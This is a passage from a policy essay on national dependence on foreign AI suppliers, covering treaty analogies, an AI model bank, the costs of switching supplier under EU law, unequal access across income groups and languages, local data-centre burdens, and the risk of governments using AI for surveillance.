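The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because only these five had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

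IAEA members have received useful technology, though less than many hoped for. The agency helps about 150 countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding, water management and other work. Its main fund for this has a target of roughly €100 million a year, or about €670,000 per country. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, mostly because the stations are expensive.

The treaty doesn't oblige any particular country to sell anything. In the 1970s, Iran, a treaty member, bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France. After its 1979 revolution and a long dispute over contracts, it never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. If an AI treaty failed to deliver access, countries that had accepted restraint could similarly decide to build the systems they had given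 up.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008, the main supplier countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology anyway. This weakened the treaty's bargain, because India got the reward without accepting the restraint. AI suppliers could weaken an AI treaty in the same way by giving a rich or strategically important outsider better terms than members get.

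Sharing technology can also undermine restraint. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that countries that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries that already wanted weapons may have asked for more of this help, so the link may not be causal. The problem is worse for AI because the same model can repair a hospital's software or attack it, so suppliers will want to watch how customers use the model.

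The record on disarmament is mixed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, and China is building more.

Countries without nuclear weapons have no way under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to force its nuclear-armed members to disarm. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that countries had a duty to complete disarmament talks as well as start them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, took several nuclear-armed countries to the court in 2014. Two years later, the court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan without ruling on whether they had broken that duty.

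Even so, the treaty has probably made its members safer. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. A country without nuclear weapons benefits when its neighbours also promise not to build them, even if the great powers never disarm. Restraint on AI systems that help people attack hospitals or make biological weapons would bring a similar benefit, but a promise not to train capable general-purpose models would not, because countries also use those models to earn money and run public services.

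### A fuel bank for AI

The IAEA also runs a uranium bank in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal fuel supply. Donors gave $150 million for it, including $50 million from an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Since 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from the bank at market prices if it has lost its supply in exceptional circumstances, has no other source and is keeping to its inspection agreement. Countries don't have to give up enriching their own uranium to qualify. No country is known to have used the bank yet.

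An AI bank could hold models and chips in a neutral country for governments whose suppliers cut them off. On the middle estimate used earlier for Kimi K3, 320 chips can serve 10,000 officials, so a bank with 1,600 chips could support five governments of that size at the same time. At Woodward and Rogoyski's large-cluster prices of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, it would cost $48 million to $80 million, and probably somewhat more for such a small order. Several dozen countries could share the bank, as long as suppliers didn't cut them all off at the same time.

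The bank would need far more maintenance than Kazakhstan's uranium bank. Uranium keeps for decades, but a stored model falls behind within months and chips wear out. Suppliers would have to deposit new models regularly and could stop doing so. They would also have to agree in advance that the bank could keep using its American chips and software during a dispute. Like Kazakhstan's bank, it should release supplies when fixed conditions are met, without a vote, because suppliers could otherwise outvote the country they had cut off.

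### How seabed miners kept their technology

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea tried to share a resource before anyone could exploit it. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and created an international authority to manage them. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value. The authority would choose one and reserve it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

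Mining companies also had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy that technology elsewhere. Rich countries would help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Developing countries had the votes to put these terms into the text, but the United States refused to sign. President Reagan objected to the compulsory technology transfer and to amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. Several rich countries then made their own arrangements to avoid competing for the same sites.

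By late 1993, enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They wanted rich countries to join, and expected profits from seabed mining had shrunk. A 1994 agreement therefore removed compulsory technology transfer, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the limits on production. Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined soon afterwards. The United States never joined, even though the new terms guaranteed it a seat on the authority's council. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

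The reserved sites survived, but they haven't always given developing countries control. Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsors a company that explores one of them, but a Canadian firm owns the company. Nobody has begun commercial mining, so there has been no income to share either.

The convention shows how little a voting majority can achieve when a few outsiders own the technology. If the Group of 77 wrote compulsory transfer of AI models into a treaty, the United States could stay out and keep selling AI on its own terms. The two-site rule would be easier to apply to AI. A supplier could divide the chips it promised into two equal groups and let the recipients choose one. This would discourage the supplier from filling one group with obsolete chips, because the recipients could take the other.

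### Fixing the hierarchy in law

The most serious objection to trading restraint for access is that it would turn a temporary lead into a legal privilege. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no other country can ever gain that status. If an AI treaty similarly named the United States and China as the only countries allowed to build frontier models, South Korea would be legally barred from catching up the way it did in memory chips, and its dependence would become permanent.

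Countries also tend to resent a fixed rank as they grow stronger. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An AI treaty that ranked countries by their computing power in 2026 could break down the same way.

Supporters can reply that the hierarchy already exists, and that suppliers currently owe dependent states nothing. This argument is persuasive for Kenya, which would give up little that it could use in the next ten years. It is much less persuasive for Britain or South Korea, which might be able to build competitive models with partners.

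A review date would help only if the treaty expired unless members renewed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave countries without nuclear weapons bargaining power when it came up for renewal in 1995. They agreed to extend it forever in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The test ban has still not taken effect, the Middle Eastern zone doesn't exist, and the extension can't be withdrawn. An AI treaty should probably expire after about five years, since the technology changes quickly.

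The Antarctic Treaty offers a model for letting countries earn full rights over time. Twelve countries could vote when it took effect in 1961, and others can gain a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. Brazil, China and India did so in the 1980s, and 29 countries can now vote. But the existing voters must all agree to admit a new one, and Canada's application has failed at several meetings.

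In an AI treaty, the inspectorate should decide which countries graduate. A country could qualify by storing weights securely, testing its models independently and reporting incidents. Britain could probably do this almost immediately, and Kenya could do it with help. Almost no country would qualify if it had to own a frontier model.

Reciprocal limits would reduce the inequality most. A ban on releasing any model that fails a safety test, for example, would apply equally to American and Kenyan companies. Dependent states could also insist that their own limits lapse if a supplier cuts them off for more than 30 days outside the agreed procedure. The United States is unlikely to accept such terms while it rejects global governance of AI. Without these terms, Britain and South Korea would do better to stay out of the treaty than to give up their chance of catching up. Kenya could sign if the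 treaty gave it real access and let it leave at short notice.

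## Rules that make it possible to change supplier

A government that can't get a treaty can still make it easier for its ministries and companies to leave a supplier. Laws can give customers the right to leave with their data, and public buyers can write further rights into their contracts. These measures help most when a supplier raises its prices or lets its service decline, and less when a foreign government orders the supplier to withdraw.

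### How users become tied to one supplier

An agency usually first uses a model through an interface, a set of rules for sending requests and receiving answers. Many developers copy OpenAI's format, so changing supplier at this stage can be as simple as editing a web address. The agency then adopts features that only one supplier offers, such as its file search, and stores years of records on that supplier's cloud. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the agency's own examples. If the model is closed, the supplier keeps the fine-tuned weights.

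AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to move to another supplier. Engineers tailor their instructions to how one model behaves, such as how literally it follows a rule, so another model may fail at the same task. Staff also learn which of the model's answers they need to check. Contracts can discourage switching too, because cloud companies give discounts to customers that commit to spending a set amount, which often includes spending on AI.

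Developers are competing to get their models into companies' daily work. According to ORF Middle East, Anthropic and OpenAI announced joint ventures with private equity firms in May 2026, worth $1.5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Such firms control hundreds of companies, which could all end up using the same developer's models.

### What leaving would cost a tax authority

Suppose a tax authority in a rich country has 5,000 officers who use a foreign model to read letters, summarise files and draft decisions. The authority pays $8 million a year for the service. The estimate below assumes that engineers cost $12,000 a month and officers $40 an hour. In the last column, a second supplier already handles a tenth of the cases, and all requests pass through software that the authority owns.

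| Cost of switching | Unprepared | Second supplier already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting 200 terabytes of files at 7 cents a gigabyte | $0.01 million | $0.01 million |
| Rewriting 40 connections to other software | $1.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Rebuilding 25 agents | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Fine-tuning the new model | $3.0 million | Already done |
| Checking 20,000 sample decisions | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
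| Paying both suppliers in full during the move (six months or two) | $4.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Training officers (two days or half a day) | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Working 5% slower at first (three months or one) | $4.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $17.4 million | $4.7 million |

If the unprepared authority expected to use the new system for five years, it would have to save about $3.5 million a year to justify moving. The current supplier could therefore charge over 40% more than an equally good rival without losing the customer. The fee for exporting data, which lawmakers have tried hardest to remove, is less than a thousandth of the total cost of moving.

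Fine-tuning a second model, employing two more engineers and losing some volume discounts would cost the authority about $6.4 million over five years. This preparation would save $12.7 million if the authority moved, so it would pay for itself if the chance of moving within the five years were about half or more. It could also help the authority even if it stayed, because the supplier could overcharge it by only about $0.9 million a year before leaving became worthwhile.

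### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud and similar services for customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Under its switching rules, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a contract can require at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to help the customer move and must keep the service running meanwhile. If moving within 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but must justify the delay. The customer can also extend the move once, for as long as it thinks it needs. After the move period ends, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

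From 12 January 2027, most cloud providers can't charge for switching at all. Until then, they can charge only what the switch costs them. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, points out that customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees, charges for moving data between two clouds they use in parallel, and their own migration costs. The tax authority would save at most $14,000.

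The Act doesn't mention AI models by name, but it probably covers many of them. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that when businesses access a model through an interface and pay by usage, the model is legally much like a cloud service. A consumer chat assistant is probably outside the rules, because its users pay for answers rather than for computing. The European Commission treats music streaming the same way.

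Covered customers can take their stored files, their requests and the model's answers, but Gauci finds no right to the model's weights. The tax authority could therefore take the examples it used for fine-tuning, but probably not the fine-tuned model. Providers of basic computing must help customers get equivalent results from the new service. Most AI services only have to offer open interfaces free of charge and follow EU technical standards once these exist. The tax authority would still have to rebuild its agents.

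Services built mainly for one customer are already exempt from the ban on switching charges and from some technical duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would widen the exemptions. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus Proposal*, custom-made services that provide more than basic computing, under contracts from before 12 September 2025, would be exempt from almost all the switching rules except those on charges. A tax authority's casework system could easily fall into this group. The member states agreed their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

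Long contracts are another weakness. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it is still unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only move its data. Providers can charge proportionate penalties for leaving early. If the tax authority had three years left on its contract and the penalty was a quarter of the remaining fees, it would owe $6 million, more than any other item in the table.

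### Gatekeepers, bundles and mergers

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large digital platforms. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains that neither had met the law's usual thresholds, which depend partly on the number of individual users. After a year-long investigation, the Commission found that proprietary technology made it hard for customers to leave and that heavy investment in AI was making it harder.

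Both companies have six months to comply. They must let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and they can't restrict switching between software services that run on their clouds. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The law was written mainly for consumer platforms, and the Commission is still investigating how well it works for cloud computing.

Rules against bundling require a company to sell its products separately, but enforcement can take years. Microsoft added its Teams chat app to its Office packages in 2017, and its rival Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020. The Commission took until September 2025 to bind Microsoft to its promise to offer Office without Teams at a lower price. An AI assistant bundled with office software could become part of every ministry's routine in much less time.

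Merger rules can stop a cloud company from buying an independent developer that customers might have switched to. They work less well when the company instead hires most of the developer's staff and licenses its models, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024. The European Commission considered this a merger but dropped the case because a court had ruled that member states couldn't refer deals to it that they had no power to review themselves. Governments could close this gap by giving their competition authorities the power to review such deals.

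### Public buyers and the Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would change how public bodies buy these services. It was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes four levels of protection from foreign control. Nearly every cloud provider to the public sector would have to meet the first, which includes keeping infrastructure and customers' data in the EU. At the second, a foreign-controlled provider would need safeguards against its home country's sanctions and export controls. The third would require European ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries, and the fourth would require the same without exceptions.

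Public buyers would also have to award bidders points for contributing to European technology. The suggested maximum is 15 out of 120, so an American bid that scored 20 points higher on price and quality would still win.

Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the proposed act would probably preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would need only the first level, and American companies could still qualify for the second through "sovereign cloud" arrangements. These would probably not survive an order like the one in June 2026. The act would also make using several suppliers an option to consider, while Open Future wants it to be the default.

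European banks and other financial firms already face a stricter rule. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to have and test exit plans for the technology services behind their critical functions. The EU could require the same of tax offices and hospitals. These institutions should also send real cases to the second supplier every week, in addition to holding drills like those in the $200 million plan.

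### Agency, interoperability and openness in a contract

Luca Belli, who studies technology law in Rio de Janeiro, offers a way to decide what such contracts should contain. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. Because most countries can't own the whole AI stack, Belli wants governments to build practical capacity on three pillars, agency, interoperability and openness. This work would span eight layers, including models, computing power, energy, connectivity, education and cybersecurity.

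The tax authority could turn each pillar into contract terms. For agency, it would own its instructions, test cases and records of past decisions, and employ people who can judge a rival model. It would also need the right to end the contract on any date it chose, for a penalty fixed in advance. For interoperability, the supplier would have to work through the authority's software and export data in an open format. Engineers could connect agents to other programs through an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol, which several leading developers support.

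For openness, the tax authority would fine-tune an open-weight model where one is good enough. It could then move the fine-tuned model to another host, saving much of the $3 million in the table, and still use a closed model for the hardest cases. This approach costs more at the start and depends on skilled staff, whom many tax authorities struggle to hire. The best time to ask for these terms is before the first contract, when the supplier is still trying to win the authority's business.

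### What happened in telecoms and cloud computing

Customers once lost their phone numbers when they changed telephone company. Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, found that letting customers keep their numbers lowered prices and increased switching where the transfer took five days or less, but not where it was slower. By that standard, the three months the Data Act allows for switching looks long, though moving a tax system is much harder than moving a phone number.

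Making it easier to switch suppliers doesn't necessarily help small companies. *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) examines Hong Kong's mobile phone market, where calls within a network were often cheaper than calls to other networks. Once customers could switch easily, this price difference made the larger networks more attractive, and the market could become more concentrated. AI customers who can switch freely may similarly choose the leading American model.

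Stronger rules changed British broadband more. Regulators made BT, the former monopoly, let rivals install their own equipment in its exchanges, and by 2008 the rivals were using about five million of its lines. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found lasting improvements in quality but an increase in broadband use only in the early years. The closest equivalent for AI would be to make developers let other companies host their models, which the Data Act doesn't require.

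There is no good evidence yet that portability rules have changed market shares in cloud computing. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for data transfers. Their combined share of the world market has since fallen from about 67% to 63%, according to figures Kirkwood cites, but newer companies that rent out AI chips probably account for much of that change. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider each year.

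### Two suppliers under one government

A second American supplier protects against many ordinary failures. A Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing, and customers with a working alternative at Amazon could have kept operating. A second supplier would also have helped in June, when the order covered only Anthropic's models.

Being able to switch between American suppliers wouldn't help against an order that covered every American company. Suppose each of two American suppliers has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. A 5% chance of an order that stops both raises the total to about 6%. Adding a third American supplier would reduce it only to about 5%. For essential services, one of the suppliers should therefore be domestic or answer to a different government.

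The Data Act's notice periods apply when the customer leaves, so the Act doesn't solve the problem of a government ordering the supplier to stop service.

### Small markets, retaliation and the cost of local rules

The EU can impose terms because few large companies would give up 450 million customers. Kenya can't, but its cloud customers benefited when the three big companies dropped their exit fees worldwide in 2024. TechRound reports that Google also stopped charging customers for moving data between clouds they use in parallel, but only in the EU and Britain. Kenya's best chance of getting similar terms is probably to copy the EU's wording exactly, since suppliers have already done the engineering and would pay little to extend it.

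Even the EU risks retaliation. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies because of EU digital rules, and named Mistral among the possible targets. The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary technology, according to the strategy quoted by Inside Global Tech. If easier switching cut those prices by 5%, Europeans would save about €13 billion a year. An extra US tariff of five percentage points on the EU's roughly €530 billion of goods exports to the US would cancel that saving if European exporters absorbed half the tariff.

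Rules that favour local companies are more likely to provoke retaliation than rules that apply to everyone. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the objections of CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google. The group has an obvious interest, but its cost argument deserves an answer. A law that requires data to stay in the country excludes cheaper foreign data centres and can leave buyers with only one or two bidders.

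Leviathan Security Group's *Quantifying the Cost of Forced Localization* (2015) estimated that such laws would make local companies in many countries pay 30 to 60% more for computing. The estimate is old, but at those rates the tax authority would pay an extra $12 million to $24 million over five years, compared with $6.4 million for preparing a second supplier. A small country would do better to require local hosting only for its most sensitive records and the fallback for essential services, and portability for the rest.

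## Dependence within countries

A government can own its data centres and change supplier freely while its people have no say over the AI they use. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center. The United States depends less on foreign AI than almost any other country, but 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

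Someone who relies on a chat assistant has to accept the company's prices and rules, and can lose the account without a hearing. Someone who claims benefits from an office that uses AI can't switch to a different benefits office. People who live in a remote region or speak a minority language depend on officials in the capital to choose models that work for them and to decide where data centres go.

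Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who can't vote there. Greater national control over AI wouldn't give them any control over the systems that handle their visas.

### Income, education and region

In the Pew survey, 41% of lower-income Americans used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income Americans. Across its member countries, the OECD (2026) found gaps of around 21 percentage points by income and by education, and 53.6 points by age.

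Income also seems to affect which AI people use. Half of American adults live in households earning at least $100,000 a year. According to an Epoch AI survey, they make up 80% of Claude's weekly users and 60% of ChatGPT's, but 37% of Meta AI's, though the Claude figure is based on only 201 users. Few people pay for better models themselves. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites bank card data suggesting that about 2% of American households have a subscription. According to Ipsos, a third of people who use AI for work have a service provided by their employer, which they would presumably lose when the job ended.

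Regional gaps within the United States are closing slowly. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that the ten states with the highest use accounted for 38% of Claude use, down from 40% in the previous report. The company now expects use per person to even out between states in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. These figures may soon be out of date, because Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% to 19% between March and August 2026.

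### Languages with many speakers and poor service

A model can fail a Yoruba speaker because it handles the language badly or because it doesn't know the fact. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems by asking eight models the same 100 questions about official statistics, in English and in four Nigerian languages. They asked each question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States.

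| Model | Nigerian questions in English | Nigerian questions in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% correct | 22% correct |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 2% |

Missing knowledge was a bigger problem than language. In English, the eight models averaged about 50% on Britain and the United States but only 20% on Nigeria. Asking in Yoruba lowered scores by another nine points. The test is narrow, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. When the researchers extended it to all 54 African countries in English, their best model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but 26% on statistics. Connecting models to national statistics offices' tables would probably fix many of these errors.

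The best models do well on more general questions. The top average score on Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a general-knowledge test in languages that include Yoruba, Swahili and Burmese, is 93.2%. But easy questions can hide gaps between languages. *XLGoBench* (2026) found that models solved simple problems almost perfectly in every language, and that gaps appeared only on harder problems, with the largest in Tamil and Telugu.

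Weaker models lose more accuracy in poorly served languages, which is a problem for countries that would have to fall back on them. Kimi K2.5 lost two-thirds of its accuracy between English and Yoruba, while GPT-5.6 lost about a fifth. In *DeepSEA* (2026), Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics in all 12 South-East Asian languages tested, but Google's small open model Gemma 3 scored 68.8% in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines. If a country lost access to foreign models, speakers of minority languages would probably notice the biggest drop in quality. National models don't necessarily help. In *VakyArth* (2026), India's Sarvam-105B translated Indian languages worse than Google's much smaller Gemma 4.

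Some languages also cost more to use, because models split their words into more tokens. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found that GPT-5 needs a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word for 20 African languages as for English, and 7.4 times as many for Amharic. Counting per word probably overstates the extra cost, since Amharic words carry more meaning than English ones. But if Kimi K3 needed even five times as many tokens in Amharic, including for its reasoning, the two clusters in the $200 million plan would serve about 5,500 officials instead of nearly 28,000.

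### Water, power and land

People who live near a national data centre may bear its burdens without using it much. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 chips in several countries, using national averages rather than measurements from real sites. With evaporative cooling, the cluster would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the Emirates and 13.7 million in Kenya.

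The Emirati figure is about the amount of water 190 residents use. But the planned five-gigawatt campus would hold 2.5 million chips, and if its operators cooled them the same way, it would use as much water as 460,000 residents. Immersing the chips in liquid would cut this by 98%. In India, 271 data centres used roughly 150 billion litres of water in 2024. The country's farms use several thousand times as much, so the harm depends on whether a data centre shares a scarce local source with farmers.

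The local benefits of data centres can be small. Syed and colleagues note that a $300 million American investment in African data centres created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs. On a weak grid, a large new data centre may also cause more power cuts for households.

Losing land can be harder to reverse. Kenya's stalled data centre was planned for Olkaria, where in 2014 the state-controlled power company moved about 150 Maasai families to make way for a geothermal plant. The World Bank's inspectors later found that the bank had broken some of its own rules on resettlement.

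Syed and colleagues want publicly funded data centres to report their water use, and governments to assess flood, drought and heat risks before choosing a site. Residents would also need the right to challenge a permit before construction starts. A fixed share of each data centre's income could pay for local water and electricity.

### Wages and bargaining power

Workers have power over an employer partly because they can stop working. Suppose an insurer loses $1 million a day when its claims staff strike. If AI can handle 80% of the claims without them, the strike costs $200,000 a day, and the insurer can hold out five times as long. The staff lose bargaining power even if they all keep their jobs.

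Governments need workers too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need helps keep states responsive to their people, and that AI could remove it. A government that lived on income from data centres would resemble an oil state. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries dependent on oil exports tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect.

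A falling labour share wouldn't by itself show that AI is the cause. In the United States, pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to about 53% by the mid-2010s, long before chatbots were widely used. Weaker unions, offshoring and the growth of very profitable companies are plausible reasons.

The AI boom could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers, because chipmakers' profits and the depreciation of data-centre equipment both count as income that doesn't go to workers. The evidence that AI was lowering the share by replacing workers would be stronger if the share fell fastest in the industries that had automated the most work.

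Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. In its scenarios, wages stay flat or rise unless growth is faster than any in history. In that case, knowledge workers suffer even though the country becomes far richer. A dependent country could do worse than the United States under such growth, because foreign companies would own much of the new wealth.

### What the remedies need

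Public access to a capable model needs a permanent budget. Someone who asks five questions a day and gets 2,000-token answers uses 3.65 million tokens a year. If the national plan's clusters are always busy, they produce a million tokens for $7, so this use would cost about $26 per person a year. Serving a million people would cost more than the plan's whole annual budget, so most countries would have to use smaller models or buy from abroad. Estonia began a programme in 2025 to bring commercial AI tools to about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils. Such a programme can narrow the gap between pupils, but it does not make the country less dependent.

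Free access may not be enough. In the Pew survey, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how. Pew didn't offer cost as an option. The Phoenix Center points out that subsidies suit affordability problems, while a gap caused by education needs a different policy. Libraries and schools could offer both the tools and someone to explain them.

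A community that wants to control its language data needs an organisation that can own the recordings and refuse to sell them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of speech from volunteers in 2018 and built its own speech-recognition system. It licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. Smaller communities may lack the engineers to build such a system, and a licence can't easily stop a company from copying material that is already online.

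The right to a human decision only works if there are enough people to review cases. If an agency makes a million AI-assisted decisions a year, people appeal 5% of them, and each review takes two hours, the agency needs about 60 full-time reviewers. They must also be able to see the evidence and overturn the decision. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, but many families had already lost their savings or homes.

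Workers' representatives need legal rights that apply before an employer installs an AI system. In Germany, elected works councils can block technology that monitors employees until they reach an agreement with the employer or an arbitration board decides. Since 2021, they have also had the right to an outside expert when they assess AI. Such rights would do much less for workers in Kenya, where most people work informally and have no employer to negotiate with.

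Citizens' shares in AI income need protection from future governments, whether the money comes from domestic companies or from taxes on foreign ones. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved it, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. A country that wants a dependable AI dividend should put it in the constitution or a trust while workers still have bargaining power.

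### Surveillance and accountability

Critics of sovereign AI fear that governments will use it to watch and censor their own people. Belli observes that governments often invoke sovereignty to justify spending and regulation without explaining how they will achieve it, which makes the term easy to misuse. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress later protests. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative, so repression and industrial policy supported each other.

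Supporters of sovereign AI reply that foreign providers aren't accountable to citizens either. Nobody outside the United States could vote against the order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A foreign company can also share users' data with its home government, or withdraw without explaining why to the people who relied on it.

Independent courts can restrain both governments and foreign companies. In 2021, Kenya's High Court ruled that the government had launched a digital identity card unlawfully, because it hadn't first assessed the risks to people's data. In 2025, the same court ordered the foreign company behind Worldcoin to delete Kenyans' biometric data. But where courts obey the government, a foreign service may be the only one where the police can't easily read users' data. People in such a country could lose more from a domestic monopoly on AI than from occasionally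 being cut off from foreign services. The domestic fallback should therefore never come with a ban on foreign or open models.

### Telling whom a programme serves

A data centre described as "sovereign" can serve patients, the police or a minister's business partner. Its contracts, rules and published results are better evidence of whom it serves than the label is.

| Test | Serves the public | Serves the government | Serves a favoured company |
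|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | People can use any lawful model | Officials approve a short list | Public bodies must buy the local one |
| Access to people's requests | Police need a court order | Security agencies can search freely | The company can use them for its products |
| Appeals | An independent reviewer can overturn decisions | The same office reviews itself | The supplier's helpdesk handles complaints |
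| Published results | Error rates by language and region | Numbers of users | Chips bought and money invested |
| Contracts | Open bidding, repeated every few years | Secret, on security grounds | One bidder, with automatic renewal |

A programme can pass some tests and fail others. Security agencies, for example, may have good reasons to keep a few contracts secret, but a school system doesn't. If officials switch off the national model for a day to drill the domestic fallback, and only the police and the contractor notice, the programme isn't serving the public.
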